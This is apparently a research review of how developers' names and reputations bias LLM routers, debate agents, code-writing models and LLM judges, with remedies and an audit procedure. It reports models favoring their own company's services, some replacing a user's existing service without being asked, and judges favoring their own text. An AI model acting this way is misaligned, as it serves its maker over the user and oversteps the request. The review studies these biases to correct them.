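A code reviewer can check a developer's reputation against the code, but a system that assigns work to models has to choose before there is any work to read. Reputation could matter most at this stage, but only if the system can read the models' names, which many routers can't do.

### What a router reads

Some routers learn from measured results. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, describe the usual process. Developers run every candidate model on a large set of questions, score all the answers and record what each one cost. From these records, the router learns to choose the model with the highest expected value of

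quality − λ × cost

where λ sets how much quality the user would give up to save money. Suppose the records predict a quality of 0.80 from a model that costs 2 cents per question and 0.75 from one that costs 0.2 cents. If λ is 0.05 per cent spent, the two values are 0.70 and 0.74, and the router picks the cheaper model.

One simple router design finds the past questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. It uses models' names only as labels, so renaming the models would not change its choices. Reputation could still affect the scores if the LLM judge that graded the answers saw the models' names, as the graders in *Value Leakage* did. In tests by Feng and colleagues with a pool of 18 models, trained routers scored 14.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best single model used for every question.

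Other systems have a language model choose from a list of candidates in its prompt. Feng and colleagues note that some of these prompts name the candidates directly. If developers also train the choosing model on measured results, that training may correct its prior associations with the names. Without such training, the model can rely only on the list and whatever it learned from its training text.

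Some published prompts list candidates without naming them. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, asked a language model to recruit a team from a numbered list that gave only a short description of each candidate's specialty, such as programming or step-by-step reasoning. The model replied with the numbers of its choices. Because the list included no names, a developer's reputation could not influence those choices.

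*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as orchestrators, which split up a task, create helper agents and choose each helper's model. The orchestrators could choose from six models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance. Gao and colleagues wrote a description of each model from public information. Such a description could convey a reputation even without a name, because public information about a model includes its developer's marketing. A judge model also scored how well the orchestrators delegated, and its instructions list choosing a model "without regard to the model cards or the subtask type" as a common failure. The benchmark therefore rewards orchestrators for relying on the descriptions, even inaccurate ones.

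*LLM Routing as Reasoning* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) removed the models' names so that the router could not use outside knowledge. The router received attributes of 25 OpenAI models, such as price and the amount of text each can take in, along with a user's preference, such as "I want a cheaper model." When the preference was "NONE", a neutral router would have recommended all 25 models or none. This router recommended only some of them in 111 of 218 runs, and it repeatedly chose the same few, including o3 and GPT-5.

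The listed attributes predicted these choices well. The router favored models that reason before answering, accept long inputs and can produce long outputs. If the router had seen the names, a reader could easily have mistaken this pattern for an effect of reputation. Removing the names may not have completely hidden which models they were, because a router that had learned OpenAI's price list could recognize a model from its price.

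### How well language models choose partners

Cao and colleagues compared the recruiter with methods that use measured performance. The models came from two pools, one with 10 versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, each trained further on different data, and one with 32 models of more varied origins. Each method picked four models, which then worked together in one of four ways, such as revising a shared draft or merging their parameters into one model. The tests covered school mathematics, questions that invite common misconceptions, and short programs. The table shows average scores (in percent) over all 12 combinations of test and way of working together.

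| How the team was chosen | Pool of 10 | Pool of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Four best individual scores | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Two best models, plus two with different measured strengths | 53.0 | 61.8 |
| Language model reading descriptions | 49.0 | 59.7 |
| Language model interviewing each candidate | 54.3 | 47.8 |

In the small pool, a language model that chose a team by reading descriptions did no better than chance. In the large pool, it matched selection by individual scores on average, but its team did worse on mathematics and better on the misconception questions in all four ways of working together.

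The comparison was somewhat unfair to the recruiter. Its prompt did not mention the task, so it had to pick an all-round team, while selection by individual scores used practice questions from the same test. The recruiter was also Qwen2.5-7B itself, a small model from 2024, and a current model might choose much better. Even interviews were unreliable, producing the best average in the table for the small pool and the worst for the large one.

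Model size was also an outdated credential in the large pool. Each candidate was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate one of 32 original models, so all the candidates were the same size. Choosing the four whose originals were largest gave an average of 51.0, barely above chance. A router that relies on a model family's old reputation could make a similar mistake.

Stronger models also seem to choose helpers better when given measured results. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, as orchestrator, three kinds of notes from earlier runs: general workflows, practical tips, and profiles of how each helper model had performed. Removing the profiles lowered its average score across four tasks by 2.49 points, compared with 1.75 for the tips and 1.22 for the workflows. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, which may exaggerate their value, but the result still suggests that descriptions written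 from public information leave out information an orchestrator needs.

### Swapping names between descriptions

A model can choose a poor partner for reasons other than a reputation prior. The recruiter in the small pool chose badly without seeing any developer's name. A model may also misjudge which skills a task needs or favor the first candidates on the list.

None of these studies swapped the names while keeping the descriptions the same, which would isolate the effect of reputation. Suppose a router must assign a programming task, and its prompt describes one candidate as a programming specialist and the other as a mathematics specialist. The router picks the programming specialist in 80 of 100 runs when that candidate is named Claude and the other is named GPT, and in 70 of 100 when the names are reversed. Most of its choices match the description in both cases, but swapping the names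 changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

Researchers would use invented names as controls and would need to vary the order of the list. In one condition, they could also add measured scores to the prompt, since extra evidence should reduce the effect of a belief about quality but not of a preference for a company. A router may detect that a description doesn't fit a well-known model, such as a low price beside the name of an expensive one. Descriptions that could apply to any candidate would reduce this problem. So would invented version numbers in real model families, since Qwen's code reviews suggest that a family's reputation can extend to versions absent from the judge's training data.

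The models in *SwarmBench* would suit this test unusually well. Gao and colleagues used orchestrators from all six companies with models in the pool, and from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had none. If the DeepSeek and Moonshot orchestrators favored the same names as the others, own-company bias could not explain the shared preference.

### Debates between agents

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. A majority vote decides the result. An agent that knows who gave each answer might give some speakers more weight than others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) modeled this weight mathematically in *When Identity Skews Debate*, then removed the speakers' labels.

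In their model, an agent holds an amount of belief αₖ in each possible answer k, and gives answer k with probability αₖ divided by the total. After each round, the agent adds a weight w_self to its belief in its own last answer and a weight w_peer to its belief in the peer's last answer. If the two disagreed, the agent's next answer follows these probabilities, where T is the new total:

- switching to the peer's answer (conformity): (α_peer + w_peer) / T
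- keeping its own answer (obstinacy): (α_self + w_self) / T

Conformity minus obstinacy therefore has two parts:

[(α_peer − α_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / T

The first part reflects what the agent already believed about the two answers, and the second, which Choi and colleagues call identity bias, reflects only who gave them. To measure identity bias, they run the debate with and without labels and subtract one difference from the other, assuming that an agent without labels must weigh both answers equally. The result is positive if the agent gives its peer too much weight and negative if it gives itself too much.

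For example, suppose an agent has 3 units of belief in its own answer, 2 in its peer's and 1 in all other answers combined. With labels, it adds 1 unit to its own answer and 3 to its peer's. The total is 10, so it switches with probability 0.5 and keeps its answer with probability 0.4, a difference of 0.1. Without labels, it adds 2 units to each, so it switches with probability 0.4 and keeps its answer with probability 0.5, a difference of −0.1. The identity bias is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2.

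Choi and colleagues tested five open models, including Qwen2.5 in two sizes and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on science, medicine, everyday reasoning and school mathematics. Each debate had five agents running on the same model, and each agent saw one peer's answer. The standard prompt introduced the agent's earlier answer as "your most recent opinion" and the peer's as coming from "other agents". The anonymous version listed both answers as numbered agent opinions in random order.

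Identity bias was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test, so the agents usually deferred too much to their peers. The larger Qwen model showed the strongest effect, on medical questions. When it disagreed with its peer, it switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, these figures were 51% and 49%. Both exceptions came from Mistral 7B, which favored its own answers in mathematics and, very slightly, in medicine.

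Some of the smaller effects are less certain. With identical agents and no labels, conformity and obstinacy should be equal on average, because nothing distinguishes an agent's own answer from its peer's. But for Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, the difference without labels was −0.157. That difference accounts for about half of the model's measured identity bias of 0.307, so measurement error may have inflated the result.

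Some of the deference may also come from the agent following the prompt's instructions rather than trusting the peer more. Both versions told the agent to "consider these agents' opinions" and update its response. In the standard prompt, "these agents" most naturally means the other agents, since the agent's own answer came under a separate heading. In the anonymous prompt, it covers both answers.

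Removing the labels made agents less likely to abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one. For the larger Qwen model on medical questions, the rate of such switches fell by 64%, while the rate of switches from a wrong answer to a peer's correct one fell by only 15%. Yet the accuracy of the final vote hardly changed in the three models for which Choi and colleagues compare it. Many questions probably produced no disagreement, and a majority vote can absorb one agent's mistake. Anonymity also removes a distortion without adding information about which answer is right. Choi and colleagues prove that in their theoretical model, the average probability of each answer stays the same from one round to the next, with or without labels.

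The labels in this study distinguish only the agent itself from its peers and name no developer. All the agents in a debate also ran on the same model, so the results show nothing about the reputations of AI companies. They do show that a bias in favor of oneself depends on the situation. Most debaters in this study were too ready to give up an answer labeled as their own, while judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* gave higher scores to work labeled that way.

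Another test comes closer to measuring the effect of reputation but is hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues told some agents to act as a doctor and others to act as a general assistant, then measured how often their peers adopted their answers to medical questions. Peers switched to the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and to the assistant's in 64%, and removing the labels cut both figures by a third. Choi and colleagues conclude that anonymity did not stop agents from using a peer's expertise. But the published debate prompt doesn't identify which peer is the doctor, so there was no expert label to remove. The sample may also be small, since the exact percentages could come from as few as 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant.

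The same method could measure reputation if the labels named developers. Researchers could keep a peer's answer the same and compare the weight it receives under the name "Claude" or "GPT" with the weight it receives under an invented model's name.

### Whose services models choose when they write code

Models also choose between companies when they write software that needs an outside service, such as file storage or translation. An early study of these choices, *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, January 2025), found that models favor particular cloud providers and sometimes replace the service in a user's existing code without being asked, according to *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 study did not examine whether models favor the company that made them.

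Catal and colleagues tested that in May 2026 with 20 kinds of programming task for which several companies offer comparable services. In one, the service is a hosted language model, so the choice is between AI developers' own products. Ten models came from companies whose services were among the options (Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI, which they grouped with Microsoft). Three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI served as controls. They measured bias as the share of tasks in which a model chose its own company's service, minus the average share in which the controls chose that service.

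When the models wrote code in a single response, six of the ten showed a statistically significant bias towards their own company. Seven of the models then worked as agents on the same tasks within a larger job, writing ten files each. The table shows the bias, in percentage points, for the three models that favored their own company most.

| Model | Single response | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
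| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.9 | 18.2 |

The gap between Gemini and the controls was 39.2 points. The rise from a single response to agentic work was 20.4 points. All seven models favored their own company when they worked as agents, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had leaned away from Google in single responses.

Agents may have become more consistent only because they knew that the ten files belonged together. To test this, Catal and colleagues had three models write all ten files in one response, without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 43% of the time, compared with 79% as an agent, and Nova Pro chose Amazon's 23% of the time, compared with 70%. GPT-5.4 Mini changed much less, from 44% as an agent to 38%. For the first two models, something about working in steps with tools evidently strengthened the preference.

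Models also tended to repeat an early choice. When the first file that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote used a Google service, Google's services made up 90% of its choices in four later files whose tasks did not depend on the first. Using one provider can simplify a project, but most of the models that Catal and colleagues could compare with the controls stuck with their own company's services more than the controls did. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the bias.

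The subtraction makes this poor evidence about shared reputations. If every other model chose Google for 30% of the tasks because all the models had trained on praise of its services, and Gemini chose it for 50%, the measured bias would be 20 points and would not include the shared preference. The remaining difference looks like own-company bias, but it could have several causes. For example, Google's models may have trained on more of Google's documentation than the controls did, which would make its services easier for them to use correctly.

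Catal and colleagues measured which services appeared in the code but not why, and they warn against inferring intent or any particular mechanism inside the models from the results. The bias may also be specific to programming. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, leaned slightly against Google in the advice tests in *Value Leakage*.

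## Ways to remove or correct the effect

The surest way to stop a developer's name from affecting a judgment is to leave it out of the text the judge receives. If the name has to stay, or the judge can infer it, users can instruct the judge to be fair, change the order in which it works, or correct its scores afterwards. These remedies are weaker, and researchers have tested them mostly on small or old models, or with labels that don't name a developer.

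### Hiding the name

In the Agentic Grading test, Claude Code and Codex favored answers based on the model names in a file. *Value Leakage* reports that an instruction to "load only the 'question' and 'answer' columns" removed this bias in both agents. The researchers tested the instruction on the everyday requests but not on the proofs.

This instruction differs from a request to ignore the names, because an agent that follows it never reads them. But it works only if the agent complies, and an agent that prints the first few rows to see how the file is organized has already read some of the names. Deleting the column before the agent opens the file avoids this risk and takes one line of code. A script could also remove the "Assisted-by" line from the copy of a kernel patch that a reviewing model receives, while the public archive keeps it for maintainers.

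Other identifiers can reveal a developer even after its name is removed. Khan and colleagues found that many models ranked news outlets similarly whether the prompt gave an outlet's name, its web address or its handle on X. The rankings did not match perfectly. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. Someone who hides AI developers' names should therefore also look for product names, links, filenames, and sentences in which a model identifies itself.

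Some published tools already hide names. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote llm-council, a program that sends a user's question to several models, has them review one another's answers, and then combines the answers into one. According to VentureBeat, the default panel is GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and each model evaluates the accuracy and insight of the others' answers without seeing names. Any design like this needs to keep the names hidden through the last step too, because a model that writes the final answer could also favor a developer.

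### Recognizing an author without a name

A judge may still recognize who wrote a text from its style. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested how well models recognize their own writing. They collected 21 models' answers to 250 prompts, covering summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. In one version, a model had to pick out its own answer when shown it beside another model's. In another, it saw a single answer and had to say whether it had written it.

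Models' accuracy at recognizing their own text varied widely with the model, the kind of text and the format, and was generally higher when the model could compare two answers. Much of the apparent recognition came from models claiming the better text as their own. St. Amand and colleagues measured each model's strength by its Elo score, a rating calculated from people's votes between pairs of answers. In the side-by-side test, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points the judge had over the other author. It fell below chance when the other author was stronger, as expected if models disown their weaker answers.

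The shortcut doesn't fully explain the results. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against an equally strong author. In the side-by-side test, 21 of 23 estimates were above chance, 17 of them clearly so. Only a few pairs of models were close to equal in strength, so these estimates rely on a fitted line.

Training a model to identify certain text as its own can also change how it ranks answers. After St. Amand and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to recognize its own text, it ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average in a later judging test. When they instead trained it to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. A second model showed smaller shifts in the same directions, but a third, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly ranked its own answers lower after training.

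These results are a bigger problem for removing self-preference than for removing the effect of reputation. Applying a reputation prior seems harder than self-preference, because the judge has to work out which other developer wrote the text rather than just recognize its own style. St. Amand and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bai and others in which most models were near chance at picking the author from many candidates, and tended to credit text to well-known model families regardless of who wrote it. A judge that credits good writing to a famous developer might then exaggerate a quality difference it had already noticed, but it would be less likely to reverse one.

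Self-preference can persist without names, as it did in two of the three judges in Popov's second study. Popov expects stock phrases, rhythm and invisible watermarks to be harder to remove than metadata.

Another model can rewrite every text in a uniform style before judging. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* did this with research proposals. Rewriting may also repair weak passages, so it suits judgments about ideas better than judgments about prose. A simpler precaution is to use judges from companies that produced none of the work.

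### Asking the judge to be fair

*Value Leakage* also tested a softer instruction to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer ...". This instruction removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. It left the agents to decide whether a column of model names was appropriate, and Codex may have loaded that column.

General instructions to be neutral have worked less well. Lehr and colleagues had models with assigned identities rate job candidates and products. Across twelve versions of the experiment, the models favored the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated six of the versions with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", the figure was 64.9%. The two averages cover different sets of tests, but when each repeated version is compared with its original, the bias was unchanged in five and slightly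 smaller in the sixth.

A better remedy for this bias may be to leave out the sentence that tells the judge which model it is, since GPT-4o's preference for its own name disappeared without that sentence. This may not help with newer models, which more often identify themselves correctly without being told.

Khan and colleagues told models not to favor any news source. This also did little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Removing the outlets' names had a substantial effect.

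The same models did respond to instructions that named a criterion. When GPT-4.1 Nano chose among Amazon sellers offering the same product, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritize price. When told to prioritize delivery, it picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. A model can act on a criterion like price because the prompt lists the prices. Ignoring a name would require the model to work out what its verdict would have been without the name, and the prompt doesn't contain that information.

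Even with the clearer instruction, the model missed the cheapest offer 30% of the time, while a program that sorts by price would always find it. If a program can check a criterion, such as whether code passes its tests, there is little reason to leave that part of the judgment to a model.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

A judge that has already leaned toward a famous name can look for reasons to support its choice. Tapwal and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called Proof-Before-Preference, which they published in May 2026. It has three steps:

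1. The judge writes notes on each text's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support each note. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
2. The notes are now final. Using only them, the judge scores each text from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores are added up to produce a ranking, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with asking directly for a verdict and with structured reasoning, in which the judge considers the same four criteria but doesn't have to commit to any evidence first. Five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. A single language model had written both summaries in each pair, but one was labeled "LLM" and the other "TradML" (traditional machine learning). The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the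 summary in the "LLM" position, first without labels and then with them.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Structured reasoning | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 → 100 | 10 → 68 | 3 → 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 → 86 | 11 → 66 | 4 → 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 → 100 | 21 → 92 | 9 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46 → 75 | 17 → 87 | 6 → 7 |
| Zephyr 7B | 51 → 100 | 14 → 81 | 5 → 5 |

Tapwal and colleagues conclude that structured reasoning made judges more susceptible to labels. Labels did cause a larger shift with structured reasoning in all five rows of their table, but partly because the starting points differed. Judges that gave a direct verdict never called a tie, so they started near 50% and could shift less. Judges that used structured reasoning called a tie in 71 to 84% of pairs without labels, but in only 8 to 22% with them.

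Counting each tie as half a win for both summaries makes the methods easier to compare. By that measure, the labels helped the favored summary by 29 to 49 percentage points with direct verdicts and by 25 to 40 with structured reasoning. Only Qwen showed a larger effect with structured reasoning than with direct verdicts. Structured reasoning therefore did not prevent the effect, but it isn't clear that it made the effect worse overall. With Proof-Before-Preference, the shift was less than half a point for every judge.

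That result is impressive, but the method achieved it mostly by calling ties. Judges using it called a tie in 82 to 94% of pairs without labels and in about as many with them. Ties were usually the right answer here, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But labels would also have no effect on a useless judge that called every pair a tie. To show that the method is practical, researchers would need to test it on pairs with moderate differences in quality and count how often it still picks the better text.

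It is also unclear how well the method would work against a reputation prior. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the two labels, three of the five judges giving direct verdicts chose each side exactly as often as before. Most of the bias therefore seems to have come from the presence of labels, which pushed the judges toward one side regardless of what the labels were. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with developers' names or larger judges.

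The judge still sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a name could influence which passages it quotes. Hiding the names until the scores are final would prevent this. Tapwal and colleagues also tested the method by padding one summary with repetition or giving it a more confident tone. These changes shifted at most 2% of its verdicts toward the altered summary, compared with 4 to 11% for direct verdicts and 8 to 14% for structured reasoning, so the method may be useful even where names are already hidden.

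An experiment in *Value Leakage* shows why it matters to fix a rule in advance. Models had to choose at random between two leisure activities. With no tools, GPT-5.5's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with its stated liking for each activity. When it had access to a clock, the model could have decided in advance that an even digit meant the first activity and an odd digit the second, but it often read the time before choosing the rule, and the correlation was still 0.53. With a simulated coin, which leaves less room to reinterpret the result, the correlation fell to 0.14. When a judge declares a tie and someone needs a winner, ordinary software should therefore make the random choice.

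### Showing every text under every name

If the names can't be removed, for example because agents address one another by name throughout a transcript, a user can show the judge each text under every name and average the scores. Suppose developer B actually wrote an essay and developer A a report. The table gives a judge's scores in two situations.

| Situation | Text | Under A's name | Under B's name | Average |
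|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names affect both texts equally | Essay (by B) | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| | Report (by A) | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Names affect only the report | Essay (by B) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| | Report (by A) | 7.3 | 6.1 | 6.7 |

When the names affect both texts equally, the report outscores the essay 6.9 to 6.6 under the true names, but the essay has the higher average. A fixed correction works just as well in this case and needs no extra scoring. If earlier tests showed that A's name adds 0.4 points, subtracting 0.4 from the report's score gives 6.5, which is below the essay's 6.6.

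The same correction fails when the names affect only the report. It lowers the report's score under its true name from 7.3 to 6.9, which is still higher than the essay's 6.8. The correction came from other texts, so it can't account for the 1.2 points that A's name adds to the report.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had this problem in Popov's first study. Its scores averaged 0.10 lower under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but Claude's name raised scores on some documents and lowered them on others. Adding 0.10 to every score under Claude's name would increase the bias on the exam answer, raising the name's advantage from 0.75 to 0.85.

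The limits of both methods are easier to see if each score is written as

q + a + b

where q is the score the text would get with no name, a is the name's usual effect, and b is its additional effect on this particular text. A fixed correction removes a and leaves b. Averaging over all the names gives every text the same average a, which cancels when the texts are compared, but each text keeps its own average b. In the second situation above, if B's name has no effect on any text, the report would score 6.1 with no name. Its average of 6.7 therefore still includes half of the bonus from A's name.

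Averaging over more names helps if their additional effects on a text are unrelated, because the variance of their average is then divided by the number of names. For Sonnet in Popov's second study, averaging over all eight filenames would have left about a tenth of the variance that labels caused in comparisons between texts, while a fixed correction would have left about four fifths.

When a judge compares several answers at once, rotating the names among the answers can replace testing every possible arrangement. Four answers and four names can be matched in 24 ways, but four rotations put each name on each answer once. The order of the answers should vary as well. If the winner changes with the names, the result to report is that the judge can't reliably tell those answers apart.

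### Using several judges

Popov also suggests averaging over several models and several runs, but did not test this. Averaging repeated runs of one judge reduces only its random variation, while averaging across judges also reduces the biases they don't share. For example, Gemini 4 Argon's preference of 0.16 points for its own developer's name would shrink to about 0.05 in an average with two judges that had no such preference.

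A panel does not remove biases that its judges share. All three of Popov's judges penalized AI names by similar amounts, so averaging their scores would hardly change the penalty. The three judges that Saraf and colleagues tested all put Claude's name first and Gemini's last, so a panel of them would have done the same. A panel is therefore least useful against the bias that a reputation shared across judges would cause.

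The University of Zurich's summary of Germani and Spitale's experiment recommends checking results with a second model, or asking each question once with the source and once without. The second method is safer because it shows directly whether the source changes the answer. All four models in the experiment agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China, so a check with a second model could easily have missed the first one's error.

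### Measured records for choosing a model

A router chooses a model before there is any output to judge blind, so it may reasonably use what people know about a developer. The aim is to replace vague reputation with results from similar tasks, and to give reputation less weight as those results accumulate.

Suppose a model's reputation suggests an average quality of m on some kind of task, and the variance of models' true averages around their reputations is v. The router also has scores from n tests, with an average of x and a variance of s² between individual tests. The weighted average described earlier for a single piece of work then becomes

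(s²·m + n·v·x) / (s² + n·v)

With v = 1 and s² = 4, reputation gets 80% of the weight after one test, 20% after 16 tests and 10% after 36. If two models have reputations one point apart but identical test results, the gap between their estimates shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2 and then to 0.1. The formula assumes that the tests resemble the task at hand and that m is right on average. If the reputation is outdated, v should be larger.

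The router also has to interpret the records correctly. Khan and colleagues replaced the names of news outlets and journals with credentials and found that models used some of them inconsistently. An outlet's age affected the models differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding year. Models were more consistent about the h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers, and always preferred the higher value. A table with the same measurements in the same units for every candidate is therefore probably safer than a written description. If a formula can determine the choice, software can make it without a language model.

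When models' track records are used in place of reputation, the judges that produced those records must not have seen the models' names, or the records will include the effects of reputation. Blind assessment also helps in code review. A model can assess a patch without knowing which coding tool wrote it, and a maintainer can then consider the tool's record, so that the record is counted only once.

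### Training judges to ignore names

No published experiment appears to have trained a judge to ignore developers' names. *Value Leakage* points out a difficulty for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. A biased answer often looks reasonable by itself, and the bias shows only when one compares answers to different versions of the prompt.

Developers could get around this by training on pairs of prompts that differ only in the name. Alongside the usual training objective, they could penalize

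(J(w, A) − J(w, B))²

where J is the judge's score for the same work w under two names. The judge might learn to ignore only the names used in training, so a test would need to include others. It might also learn to ignore sources that matter, such as whether a medical claim comes from a clinical trial or an advertisement.

A more modest step is to keep names out of the data that judges train on, or to assign them at random. Song and colleagues found that models learned to favor an invented shop when its name usually appeared on the better product. Random names would remove this pattern. In the recognition experiments, St. Amand and colleagues changed which author a judge favored with only a few hundred training examples, which suggests that small amounts of training can matter. They also warn that models might pick up such a preference by accident while training on related tasks.

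### Auditing a pipeline

Because judges rarely mention the names that sway them, an audit has to change the names and see what happens:

1. Record everything the judge receives, including the system prompt, filenames and the output of any tools. Search it for the names of companies, models and products.
2. Collect real examples of the work, with plenty of close calls, since a small bias changes few other verdicts.
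3. Run each example with no name, with the names of several developers, and with at least two invented model names. Rotate the names, vary the order of the texts, and keep everything else the same.
4. Run some prompts again without changing anything. Names have an effect only to the extent that they change more verdicts, or shift scores further, than repetition does.
5. Look at the results for each name and each text as well as the average. Opposite effects on different texts can cancel out and hide a bias that matters in individual cases.
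6. If the names change decisions that matter, remove them with software before the judge runs. Then ask the judge to guess who wrote each text. If it does better than chance, style is still giving the authors away.
7. Repeat the audit after any change to the judge, the prompt or the surrounding software, because each can change the effect of a name.

To detect a difference d between two names on a single text, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of finding a real difference, an auditor needs about 21·σ²/d² scores under each name, where σ is the standard deviation of repeated scores. For a judge whose scores vary as little as Sol's, with σ around 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 47 scores per name.

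Adding texts usually makes the estimate more precise than scoring the same texts more times. With the four documents in Popov's first study, the standard error of the average effect of Claude's name would stay at about 0.3 points no matter how many times Sonnet scored them, while 100 documents would reduce it to about 0.06. The cost is modest for short texts. Popov paid $47.66 for the 25,920 scores in the second study.
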